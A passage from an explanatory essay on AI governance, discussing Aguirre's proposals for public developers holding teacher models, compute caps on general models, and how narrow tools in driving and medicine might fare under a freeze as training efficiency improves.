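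The drawback is that a few companies would hold models that nobody else could have. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that people with the full version of a powerful model have far more power than those who use it through a restricted service, and that this imbalance could destroy society. Aguirre also worries about concentrated power, but doubts that publishing models would do much to prevent it. He suggests public or nonprofit developers with a legal duty to serve the public. Such a developer could hold the teacher model and let many companies make narrow tools from it.

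Governments could also stop companies from building larger general models while letting them keep using the existing ones as teachers. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models no larger than GPT-4, with more refinement and fine-tuning, could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. Evidence from driving gives this some support, since EMMA needed more driving data, not a larger general model, to beat Waymo's older planner. Developers of clinical assistants could use retrieval to add new drugs and guidelines without pretraining another model.

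But narrow tools trained with old general models as teachers would probably improve more slowly. One objection, made in a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, is that a ban could block the AI people need for protection, such as a system that quickly designs a vaccine against a new virus. The size of the loss depends on how much narrow tools improve when their teachers do. A developer could measure this by training the same driving model on the same driving data with several generations of general teacher. If the later teachers added little, a freeze would do little harm to drivers and passengers. The result might be different for medicine, where more of the tool's skill comes from the general model.

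Even under a fixed cap on training compute, teacher models would get better as developers found more efficient training methods. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved as quickly, a result that once took 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁵ three years later. This would help makers of narrow tools, but it would also make general agents possible below the cap. The regulator would then have to lower the cap, and might eventually have to restrict models that toolmakers were already using as teachers.
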